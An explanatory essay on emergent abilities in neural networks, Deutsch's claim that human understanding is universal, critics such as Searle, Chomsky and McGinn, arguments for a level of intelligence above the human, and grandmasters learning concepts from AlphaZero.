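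*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies a similar idea to model size. It assumes that a model can do a task that combines several skills only if a path connects every pair of those skills. When the model passes a certain size, these paths form and the ability to combine skills appears.

Unlike most claims about sudden abilities, these theories specify both a control parameter and an order parameter. Researchers know the objects, properties and rules of the artificial language because they invented them, but nobody has a similar list of the skills in a large language model or the links between them. The theories are therefore still mostly analogies when applied to real models.

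### Predicting a jump

A good theory should also predict when a jump will happen. Nanda and colleagues could follow the rotation procedure as it formed, but they had no general way to predict when the score would rise. They also needed to know the finished procedure before they could measure its progress.

Researchers can measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect by letting small models try each problem many thousands of times. If the success rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as the models get larger, researchers may be able to extrapolate the curve before the models get anything right on an ordinary test.

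Wu and Lo (2024) proposed another method, which predicts sudden gains on multiple-choice tests. They found that growing models often get worse at the hardest questions before improving. On easier questions, the models improve, slip back and then improve again. For a while these changes cancel out and the average score stays flat, then it rises quickly when the models improve on both kinds of question at once. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, which predicted the rise better than the usual single S-shaped curve. But they used existing results to sort the questions by difficulty, which makes the method harder to apply to a new task.

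The experiments with random seeds suggest a limit to any such forecast. If success depends partly on the starting weights, a researcher can predict only the probability that the model will learn the ability in a given training run.

### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues hold that even a genuine jump in scores counts as emergence only if the network has developed a new and simpler internal organisation. They also doubt that such jumps can be compared to boiling water, because temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with a vast amount of human writing.

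The network that learned modular addition is a good example of emergence by their standard. Five frequencies describe its behaviour better than its thousands of weights do, and removing those frequencies destroys the ability. But this new organisation formed gradually, before the score jumped, so the emergence was not the sudden part of grokking.

For larger networks, they find some evidence more persuasive than test scores. They cite work by Guth and Ménard on image networks, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed form at the same point as an unusual peak in the error. They are more cautious about a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal picture of the board, but later work suggested that this was a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

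Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have since found better examples. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how models continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with unfamiliar words. Early layers replace the words with abstract symbols, middle layers continue the pattern of symbols, and later layers turn the next symbol back into a word. A simple decoder could identify the symbol from the model's internal activity with more than 98% accuracy, even for words the decoder had not been trained on. The researchers found this organisation in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but not reliably in four versions of the older and smaller GPT-2, which also did badly on the task.

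This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues asked for, because it is a simple description of what happens inside the model and holds for different words and several kinds of pattern. The mechanism also seems to change between GPT-2 and later models. But the later models also had more and better training data, so the change may not be due to size. Yang and colleagues also compared finished models, so we can't tell from their results whether the organisation appeared suddenly.

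Havlík takes a broader view and argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent because they come from the cooperation of many simple parts and nobody can work them out from those parts. He also doubts that researchers can generally translate what a network has learned into explicit rules, though Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that learned modular addition. Even if Havlík is right about large networks, an ability that is hard to explain may still have developed smoothly.

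### One test and a composite index

The same models can seem to leap ahead on one test and improve steadily on a combination of tests. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. The score for each level is based on the square of the ratio between the number of actions people need and the number the program needs, so a program that takes ten times as many actions as people earns 1% rather than 10%.

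According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best AI model at the test's release scored 0.50%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text, but the 62.7% is fairer to compare with the other scores because it comes from the foundation's standard software.

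Squaring exaggerates the early part of this rise. If each model were equally efficient on every level, the three scores would correspond to about 7%, 55% and 79% of human efficiency. This conversion is rough, because a model scores zero on any level it fails. The improvement was very fast by either measure, but the July result shows that it did not happen in a single step.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests in its Capabilities Index. Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. In its basic form, a model with ability C should score

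1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

on a test with difficulty D, where a determines how steeply scores rise with ability. Suppose D is 160 and a is 0.5. Models with abilities of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170 would then score about 1%, 8%, 50%, 92% and 99%. Ability rises in equal steps, but most of the improvement in the score comes in the middle.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) a score of 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model of that name 167. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, scores on the imaginary test above would rise from 1% to 99% in about 16 months.

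Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore compatible with steady progress overall. The foundation also chose tasks that people could do and current models could not, so scores were bound to start near zero, and developers then had a clear target to work towards.

Some abilities could still improve suddenly while the index rises steadily, because the formula assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, and a sudden gain on two or three tests would hardly affect that number. A different formula could also stretch the scale and change the shape of the curve. But if a new internal organisation had suddenly improved many abilities at once, the index should have jumped. The closest thing to a jump in Epoch's data is an increase in the rate of progress, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

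## Whether human understanding is already universal

A program could beat people on every test in Epoch's index without understanding anything that people could not come to understand. The physicist David Deutsch claims that human understanding has *universality*, meaning that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, other minds may think faster and remember more, but none can be on a higher level, because that would require understanding things that people cannot.

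Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding is already universal. *Book Review*, a summary of the book on the website GreaterWrong, illustrates the claim with a chimpanzee, which will never understand trigonometry, whereas nothing is beyond people in that way. Deutsch does not mean that anyone will ever understand everything. In a 2021 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that he could not understand the distribution of prime numbers, or even the market for copper. Deutsch replied that nobody understands anything fully, but that people can always understand it better.

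### From pencil and paper to explanation

The simplest version of the argument has three steps:

- A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computation.
- Explaining something is a kind of computation, because brains do it and a computer can simulate a brain.
- So people can carry out whatever computation any other mind performs, and no explanation is closed to them.

The first step is well established. In 1936 Turing based his imaginary computer on a clerk who does sums on squared paper. Some machines of this kind are universal, meaning they can run any program that any other computer can run. A universal machine can be very simple. Yurii Rogozhin described one in 1996 with only 22 rules, each giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Anyone who can follow 22 rules can therefore do whatever the largest computer does, given enough time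 and paper.

The second step depends on physics. In *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that he thinks of Turing's discovery as a fact about physical objects, since a computer can mimic any of them. The philosopher John Searle objected that people have always compared the brain to the latest machine, including the steam engine. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reader's notes, records Deutsch's reply that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can simulate everything neurons do. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate, but few neuroscientists have accepted this.

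Most of the dispute is about the third step, and Deutsch does not rely on it alone. Deep Dish's *Book Review* points out that he thinks universal computation is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A hobbyist can get a Game Boy to run any program, but that alone does not enable it to explain the universe. People can also create explanations by guessing how something works and then looking for faults in the guess. Deutsch thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that the ability is unlimited in any mind that has it.

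### The jump to universality

Deutsch supports this all-or-nothing view with examples from the history of technology. In early writing systems, each sign stood for a word, so a new word needed a new sign, whereas an alphabet can spell words that nobody has coined yet. The ancient Greeks had a highest-valued numeral and had to repeat it or add new symbols to write larger numbers. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number if a digit's value depends on its position. In the 1820s, Charles Babbage designed a machine that could calculate only certain mathematical tables, and he later designed one that could have run any program.

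Deutsch calls this kind of change a *jump to universality*. A system improves gradually until one more improvement greatly extends what it can do, making it "universal in some domain". He thinks such a system has to be digital, meaning that it corrects small errors by returning each signal to the nearest standard value. Otherwise errors build up. A device that makes a quantity 0.1% too large at each of 1,000 steps ends with 2.7 times the correct value.

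He thinks human minds made a similar jump, though he told Cowen that there was probably no discrete break in evolution. Our ancestors' brains gradually became able to store more behaviours learned from others. Complicated behaviours are hard to learn by imitation alone, so learners had to guess what the behaviours were for. On this account, people were able to explain things tens or hundreds of thousands of years before they used that ability for much besides copying one another.

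The Fourmilab website's 2011 review of the book calls the change a phase transition. This is only an analogy, because nobody has identified an order parameter for it. But the example of numerals shows that a small change in a system can greatly extend its reach.

The examples also show that a system is universal only for a particular domain. An alphabet covers the sounds of a language, and the ten digits cover the whole numbers, which do not include fractions. Wolfram Science gives human language as an example of universality, but claims only that it can describe an *almost* arbitrarily wide range of things. Deutsch's argument requires minds to be universal for all possible explanations. Nobody has defined that domain, so nobody can check that human minds cover it the way anyone can check that the digits cover the whole numbers.

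### Whether a limit would be supernatural

Deutsch has a more general reason for thinking that nothing lies beyond human understanding. He told Cowen that believing in a barrier to understanding is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural, because anything beyond the barrier might as well be the work of Zeus.

But a limit on what a system can discover need not be supernatural, and Deutsch describes one himself. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he points out that no species has evolved the ability to make campfires, though many would have benefited. Evolution needs every intermediate step to be useful, and a partly made campfire is useless. It could produce a beetle that squirts boiling water at its enemies, because squirting cold or warm water already helps a little. A person can imagine the finished fire first and work towards it.

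Evolution creates knowledge, but there is some knowledge it cannot create because of how it works. Human thought could have the same kind of limit. Deutsch would reply that explanation has no such restriction, but that assumes what he needs to prove.

### Carrying out a program without understanding it

In 1980 Searle gave the best-known objection to the third step. He imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by matching the incoming symbols to a rule book and copying out the symbols it prescribed. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, but he wouldn't understand a word. Someone who carried out a superior mind's computation with pencil and paper would be in the same position.

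A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. This may be right, but it does not help Deutsch, because the person in the system would still be unable to understand what the whole system understands.

Deutsch himself distinguishes between calculating and understanding. He gives the example of a network of dominoes that tests whether 641 is a prime number, with one domino that stays standing if it is. He told Naval that someone could follow every domino and predict that this one will not fall, without knowing that this is because 641 is prime. He also says that the mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture and then wrote down Einstein's equations of gravity without understanding them. Historians dispute how much Hilbert worked out by himself, but the example shows that Deutsch does not think writing the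 right symbols is enough for understanding.

Being able to carry out any computation therefore does not show that people can understand any explanation. The case for universality depends on their ability to create explanations.

### A trillion steps by hand

At one step a second, a person would need about 32,000 years to carry out a trillion steps, while a computer that does a billion steps a second needs 17 minutes. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one of these a second would need about 6,300 years.

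Deutsch argues that if another mind has only more speed and memory, the difference is minor, because people can make it up with computers, just as they have long done with pencil and paper. He cites a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

One participant in the discussion replies that Einstein's pencil helped because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them. A simulation of a person down to the smallest particle would not help its builder understand that person in the same way. The participant accepts that someone whose brain gradually gained new parts might come to understand anything, but they might be unable to explain that understanding to their earlier self, just as an adult cannot explain semiconductor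 physics to a kindergartner.

Another participant objects that only a machine with infinite memory is universal and that people are finite, so there is "no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." This overlooks that a finite person can still have a rule that would work for any input, as someone who counts brackets does. But the objection does show that Deutsch's claim is about what people could do with unlimited resources. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he used *universality* more strictly, for machines that do not need impracticably large resources, which excludes a clerk with a pencil.

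### How much adults can hold in mind

In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded that adults can hold only about four separate items in mind when they can't rehearse or group them. The limit also affects reasoning. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several factors affected one another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for chocolate than for carrot cake, and that difference might depend on whether the cakes have icing. The participants were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. They had the graphs in front of them, so the difficulty was relating the factors to one another, not remembering them.

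Nested clauses cause a similar problem. Most people can understand "The mouse the cat chased ran", but few can follow "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran" without stopping to work it out. The linguist Fred Karlsson searched texts in seven European languages and reported in 2007 that writers never nested clauses more than three deep and speakers hardly ever went past one. People can even fail to notice that such a sentence is missing a verb. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that readers rated sentences like "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated", in which "the maid" has no verb, about as highly as complete ones.

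People have two main ways around these limits. One is to change the notation. "The dog bit the cat that chased the mouse that ran" describes the same three events and is easy to follow, because a reader can finish with each clause before starting the next. Similarly, a pupil who writes down each carry in a long multiplication only has to keep a few digits in mind at a time.

The other is to group items into familiar chunks. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating lists of digits for over 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, mainly by treating groups of digits as running times, such as 3:49 for a mile. His memory for letters stayed at about six, so he had learned to use a small memory better without enlarging it.

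### Whether aids remove a limit or move it

Chunking can let a small memory cover many items. If someone can hold four chunks, and each chunk stands for four smaller ones, and so on, then five levels of chunks cover 1,024 items. A mathematician can use the word "prime" without thinking through the whole definition each time.

This works well when a problem splits into parts that a person can solve separately and then summarise briefly. Halford's graphs were hard because the question involved all the factors at once. People might still answer it on paper by breaking it into smaller comparisons, but the number of comparisons grows quickly.

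If a yes-or-no answer depends on n yes-or-no facts, someone can always work it out in small steps that each combine only two facts or earlier results. In this sense, pencil and paper remove the limit. But in his 1949 work on circuits, Claude Shannon proved that for almost all possible rules linking the facts to the answer, the number of steps is at least about 2ⁿ/n. For 50 facts, that is more than 22 trillion steps, or about 700,000 years at one step a second.

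Most of these rules have no pattern, while the known laws of physics are fairly simple, so Shannon's result does not show that nature contains anything too complicated for people to understand. It does show that breaking a problem into small steps can replace a limit on memory with a limit on time. Even someone who finished all the steps might not see why the answer was right.

### Why the argument does not cover a chimpanzee

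Chimpanzees have learned far more than 22 associations between symbols. If a trainer taught one to follow Rogozhin's 22 rules, it could also carry out any computation, given unlimited time, paper and patience, but nobody would conclude that it could understand trigonometry. So unless chimpanzees' understanding is universal too, the ability to follow such rules is not enough to show that human understanding is.

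DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer who defended universality on LessWrong, faced this objection. The reply was that even an ant's brain may be able to carry out any computation, but universal learning depends on the brain's software rather than its hardware. Deep Dish similarly describes Deutsch as holding that a chimpanzee is not a person but would be one if somebody could install the right program in its brain.

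Deutsch's evidence that apes lack this program comes mostly from the psychologist Richard Byrne's observations of wild gorillas. Deutsch told Cowen that a gorilla takes months to learn a complicated way of getting food. If it then loses the use of a thumb, it keeps making a movement that no longer does anything, apparently because it never knew what the movement was for. Cowen compared this to people who keep borrowing at high interest. Deutsch replied that a person who does something foolish will have an explanation for it, even if it is a stupid one.

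This is reasonable evidence that gorillas do not understand some of what they do. But people also keep habits after the reason for them has gone, and when they explain their actions afterwards, they do not always give the real causes. The gorillas' behaviour also does not show what apes could learn under better conditions.

Differences among people make the boundary harder to draw. Naval says in another interview that a mind can absorb any idea, given time and effort. One of DragonGod's critics asked whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at what point it suddenly becomes true. Defenders can answer that every healthy adult is universal and that some just need more time. Another participant suggested that chimpanzees are universal learners too, and that only their short lives and small working memories keep them from mathematics.

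The main difficulty for universality is that it depends on what resources we assume minds have. If they have unlimited time, memory and patience, it is hard to see why chimpanzees would not be universal too. If they have only their actual resources, people have limits as well. To avoid both conclusions, Deutsch has to identify an all-or-nothing ability that people have and chimpanzees lack.

The ability to create explanations might be one, but Deutsch admits that nobody can yet explain how it works. Deep Dish criticizes the theory for treating "creativity" as a black box. One of Deutsch's own rules is that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. By that standard, he does not understand creativity well enough to rule out degrees of it or a more powerful form.

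### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky defended the opposite view in the 1970s. He distinguished *problems*, which people can hope to solve, from *mysteries*, which are beyond the human mind. He pointed out that a rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number.

Chomsky thought the innate structure that gives people their abilities also limits them. A child can learn a language from scattered examples because the brain is prepared for certain kinds of grammar, and for the same reason would struggle with very different kinds. Similarly, the genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. He argued that if people discover scientific theories because their minds favour some kinds over others, they will probably miss true theories of other kinds.

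This is plausible for grammar, but less so for science. People invent notations, learn from mistakes and accept ideas that at first seem absurd, such as the curvature of space and time. A mind that finds an idea unnatural may still be able to understand it eventually.

The philosopher Colin McGinn applied Chomsky's idea to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people are closed to it. He argued that we can't find this property by examining our own minds, which shows us experiences but not the brain, or by looking at the brain, where we see only objects in space. He thought theories about the brain wouldn't help either, because they extend what we perceive and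 so would never need to mention experience.

McGinn thought that the missing property was ordinary and that a differently built mind might find it easy to understand, so his view is not the belief in the supernatural that Deutsch describes. But his argument depends on the premise that people can form new concepts only by extending what they perceive or find in themselves. Physicists have formed concepts, such as quantum states, that are very unlike anything anyone perceives. McGinn could say that these concepts still come from perception through analogy and mathematics, but then it is unclear why they could not also lead to an explanation of consciousness.

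In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it cannot understand the question either, so it is never puzzled. People can ask about consciousness and free will and say a good deal about what an answer should explain. Dennett also pointed out that language lets people understand an unlimited number of new sentences. He saw no good reason to think that people could not understand the best answer if someone could write it as a book of short, clear sentences.

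Being able to state a question is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that we can answer it. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fermat claimed it around 1637, but mathematicians did not prove it until the 1990s, and few people can follow the proof. A reader could likewise understand every sentence of a million-sentence book without grasping how they fit together.

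Dennett's reply also covers only questions that people can ask. If some ideas are closed to us, the questions about them may be too, and we would not notice that anything was missing. One participant in the LessWrong debate asked what part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made about ants before humans existed. Cognitive closure is therefore hard to refute, but it is also hard to support, because nobody understands the human mind well enough to prove what it must get wrong, as someone can with the machine that matches brackets.

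### Checking a proof and grasping it

With some computer-assisted proofs, people can know that a theorem is true without fully seeing why. The best known is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Their proof of this result, the four-colour theorem, used more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

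The plan of the proof is easy to understand. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. But there can't be a smaller one, so no map needs five colours.

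A mathematician can follow this reasoning and, with enough patience, check any single arrangement. But nobody seems to have a reason why all the arrangements work, apart from the fact that each one does. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof, because no person could survey all of it. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had used a program to check every logical step of a later version, which made the result more certain but no easier to understand.

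Other proofs contain even less to understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. Another program can check it, but it contains no explanation of the result beyond the fact that every possible colouring fails.

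Deutsch can reply that a better explanation may turn up. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the number of arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, and somebody may yet find a proof that needs only a few. Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s gives some support to both sides. Take the statement "This statement has no proof in system S shorter than a trillion symbols", where S is a reliable set of mathematical rules. If the statement had such a short proof, S would have proved something false, so the statement must be true. S can also prove it by checking every shorter proof, but the resulting proof is enormously long. So a short true statement can have only very long proofs within one system, yet people can see why it is true in a few lines by reasoning about the system from outside.

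Nobody knows whether there is always such a shortcut. A mind that could consider all 633 arrangements at once might see a common reason where people see only a list. If people could find the same reason through a shorter proof, that mind would only have found it sooner. If no shorter proof exists, it would understand something that people could check but never understand.

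## Arguments for and against a level above human intelligence

Nobody has yet encountered a mind that grasps things people can check but not understand. The case for a level above human intelligence has rested mostly on a comparison between humans and apes, though machines now provide some evidence too.

### The argument from apes

Six or seven million years ago, our ancestors probably had minds much like a chimpanzee's. The human brain has since roughly tripled in size, but its layout is much the same. This is a modest biological change, yet people can learn calculus and chimpanzees apparently cannot. There is no sign that it was the last change of its kind, so a further change, in a brain or a machine, might make it possible to learn things that no person can learn now.

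The argument's conclusion is only that a higher level is plausible. Someone who rejects the argument has to show that the step from ape to human was not a change in reach, or that such a step can happen only once. Deutsch argues for the second when he claims that human understanding is already universal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we could. Evolution has had only a few hundred generations since the first farms to improve the human brain, so we are probably still close to that minimum. But a species that barely crosses a threshold can still gain all the abilities that lie beyond it, just as a child who has only just learned to write numbers using the digits 0 to 9 can already write any whole number.

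### Faster minds and different minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In a passage quoted on the website Afflictor, he argued that animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, and that people adapt far faster because they can test ideas in their heads. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as great a change as the one from animals to humans.

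Imagination did more than save time, because it let people picture a finished campfire, which evolution could never reach because the intermediate stages are useless. But running the same simulations faster adds only speed. Vinge recognized this difficulty when he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would need more than extra speed.

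Bostrom separated three forms of superintelligence:

- *Speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- *Collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group in many fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

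Only quality superintelligence could be a higher level in the sense of a change of reach. Bostrom supports the idea by pointing out that some people of normal general intelligence lack a narrow ability, such as recognising tunes. He infers that such abilities need special brain circuits, and that there may be useful abilities no human has. But lacking an ability does not always put a subject out of reach, since someone who can't recognise tunes can still learn music theory.

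Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also rely on the comparison with apes in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, they accept that intelligence is more than a single number and that smarter machines may run into bottlenecks, but reply that human intelligence has limits too and people still reached the moon. They see "a clear and qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees, and think another could open between machines and people. They are right that there is no obvious reason for machines' limits to be close to the human range. But a machine could go far beyond that range without learning anything that people could not learn more slowly.

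### Whether the step can happen twice

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the comparison with apes is misleading. He thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that improves over generations. He calls these *zero-to-one* differences. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and after that it can only improve its theories. He adds that most of this step happened through culture, among people with brains like ours.

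Culture explains most of the gap in knowledge, but the argument from apes is about what a mind can learn. Vinding accepts that early humans probably had about the same potential to learn science as we do. Apes that grow up among people do not seem to have that potential, so a biological change had to come first.

His other point rules out only a repeat of the same step. An ancestor who had just begun to shape stones could have said that nobody can take the step to toolmaking twice. That would have been true, but it would not have ruled out different steps later. People can list the zero-to-one steps already taken, but not those that may lie ahead.

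Vinding's best argument is that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have general concepts for understanding other minds. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish don't understand us because they cannot understand anything abstract, whereas people have sciences of minds and computers. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer built around a star. We can already calculate how much computing it could do, and game theory suggests that its parts would compete for resources.

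This is a real difference between our position and a chimpanzee's, so a greater mind would not be a complete mystery to us. But we can know general facts about a mind without understanding most of what it knows. For example, a biologist can calculate how much energy a mathematician's brain uses without being able to follow her proof.

Vinding also uses chess to question how far intelligence could surpass ours. He cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 700 points above the best human, a small gap compared with the range of human ratings. But chess skill has a limit, since a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve, and nobody knows of a similar limit in mathematics or engineering.

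### One past case

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, argues that the rise of humans is not part of a general pattern in which cleverer animals dominate less clever ones. Chimpanzees do not control the forest, and the lions and leopards they live alongside sometimes kill them. The essay concludes that something more specific than extra intelligence separated humans from other animals. There may be a similar divide above us, but a single past case is weak evidence for one.

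The proposed transitions in nervous systems could provide more cases. If central nervous systems and recurrent brains each allowed animals to learn things they couldn't before, this kind of change has happened several times, and another would be less surprising. However, the evidence that these transitions changed what animals could learn is incomplete. They were also spread over hundreds of millions of years, so we can infer almost nothing from them about when to expect the next one.

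We should also expect to find ourselves at the top, because the first species able to ask whether there is a higher level will probably be the most intelligent so far, whether or not such a level exists. Our position is therefore poor evidence for or against a higher level.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Kelly expected engineers to build many kinds of mind with different strengths, because improving one ability usually means giving up some of another.

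His objection counts against ranking all minds on a single scale, but a higher level does not require such a scale. A machine would reach a higher level if it could learn one important thing that people never could. Trade-offs also constrain a system less if it can grow. A person with a calculator is better at arithmetic and no worse at anything else, and a large machine could similarly contain many specialised parts.

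Kelly's point is still a good reason not to infer too much from success in one field. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that machines could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

### When a lead matters as much as a level

One commenter on the GreaterWrong essay imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed within a few days. Everyone else would be only about 30 times as fast as the commenter. A mind 10,000 times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in less than an hour.

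Someone who has to compete with a superhuman mind may not care whether its ideas are beyond human understanding or just a thousand years ahead. The difference matters if the machine is willing to teach. People could eventually learn whatever a merely faster mind had discovered, and good explanations would save them most of the time needed to discover it themselves. But if the mind were on a higher level, people could never understand some of its discoveries, however well it taught.

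### Limits on brains

Evolution has not produced a level of intelligence above the human, which may seem odd if such a level is possible. This may be because larger brains have disadvantages unrelated to how well they think.

The first limit is energy. A brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or roughly 500 for a human brain, so doubling the number of neurons would take about 500 more. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2012 that an ape with a human-sized body and brain would have to eat for more than nine hours a day on a raw diet. Cooking and farming have loosened this limit, but too recently for the extra food to have had much effect on brain evolution.

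Nerve signals are also slow. The fastest fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, and many in the cortex carry them at less than 10. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, while light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in the same time.

Making a brain larger makes the delays worse. A brain twice as wide in every direction has eight times the volume, but its signals have twice as far to go and must travel twice as fast to arrive on time. In fibres with an insulating coat of fat, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, so each long fibre has to be twice as thick as well as twice as long, which takes up 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the space. The larger brain therefore has room for no more of these fibres than the smaller one.

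A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A newborn human's brain is already less than a third of its adult size, compared with about two-fifths for a chimpanzee. More growth could happen after birth, but a child would then need care for even longer.

Food supply and the width of the birth canal limit the size of a human brain, but not of a computer, which can fill a building. A computer must still get rid of heat, and its signals can't travel faster than light, but these limits allow far larger and faster systems than a skull does. Size alone may not be enough to reach a higher level, though, since elephants have far more neurons than people but show no sign of understanding more.

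### What a different architecture could add

A much larger working memory is the most obvious candidate for what could put a mind on a level above the human, because adults can hold only about four items in mind at once. Four items form 11 groups of two or more, while twenty form over a million. A mind that could consider all twenty together might notice a pattern that a person, looking at a few at a time, would miss. People may still be able to learn the pattern if someone finds a notation that breaks it into small pieces. The extra memory would put a mind on a higher level only if it revealed useful patterns that no notation could make simple enough for people to understand.

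Machines can also copy knowledge directly. One commenter on the GreaterWrong essay points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while a program could copy itself in seconds or minutes. In the simple model of culture, knowledge reaches a ceiling because each generation loses some of what it inherits. Perfect copying removes this ceiling. However, copying changes how much a population of machines knows, not what any one of them could learn. Combining what two separately trained networks have learned is also harder than duplicating one of them, because each may store the same idea differently.

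A machine might redesign itself. People can learn better methods, but they can't add a new region to their cortex. Redesign could let a machine solve problems it couldn't solve before, just as a bracket-matching machine could handle any depth of nesting if it became able to add memory whenever it ran out.

The GreaterWrong essay replies that nobody can usefully read the "source code" of today's neural networks, so a machine made of them might not understand its own design either. But it could still improve by trial and error without that understanding, as the human brain did through evolution.

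### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It became much stronger than any person, so it may use chess concepts that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn these concepts.

The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the program's chosen line of play with weaker lines from its search. They then looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the chosen line from the others, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

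Most of these candidates failed one of two tests. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero trained on example positions for each concept, and the concept passed only if this training helped that version choose the right moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

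Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores below are calculated from the published percentages and puzzle counts.

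| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

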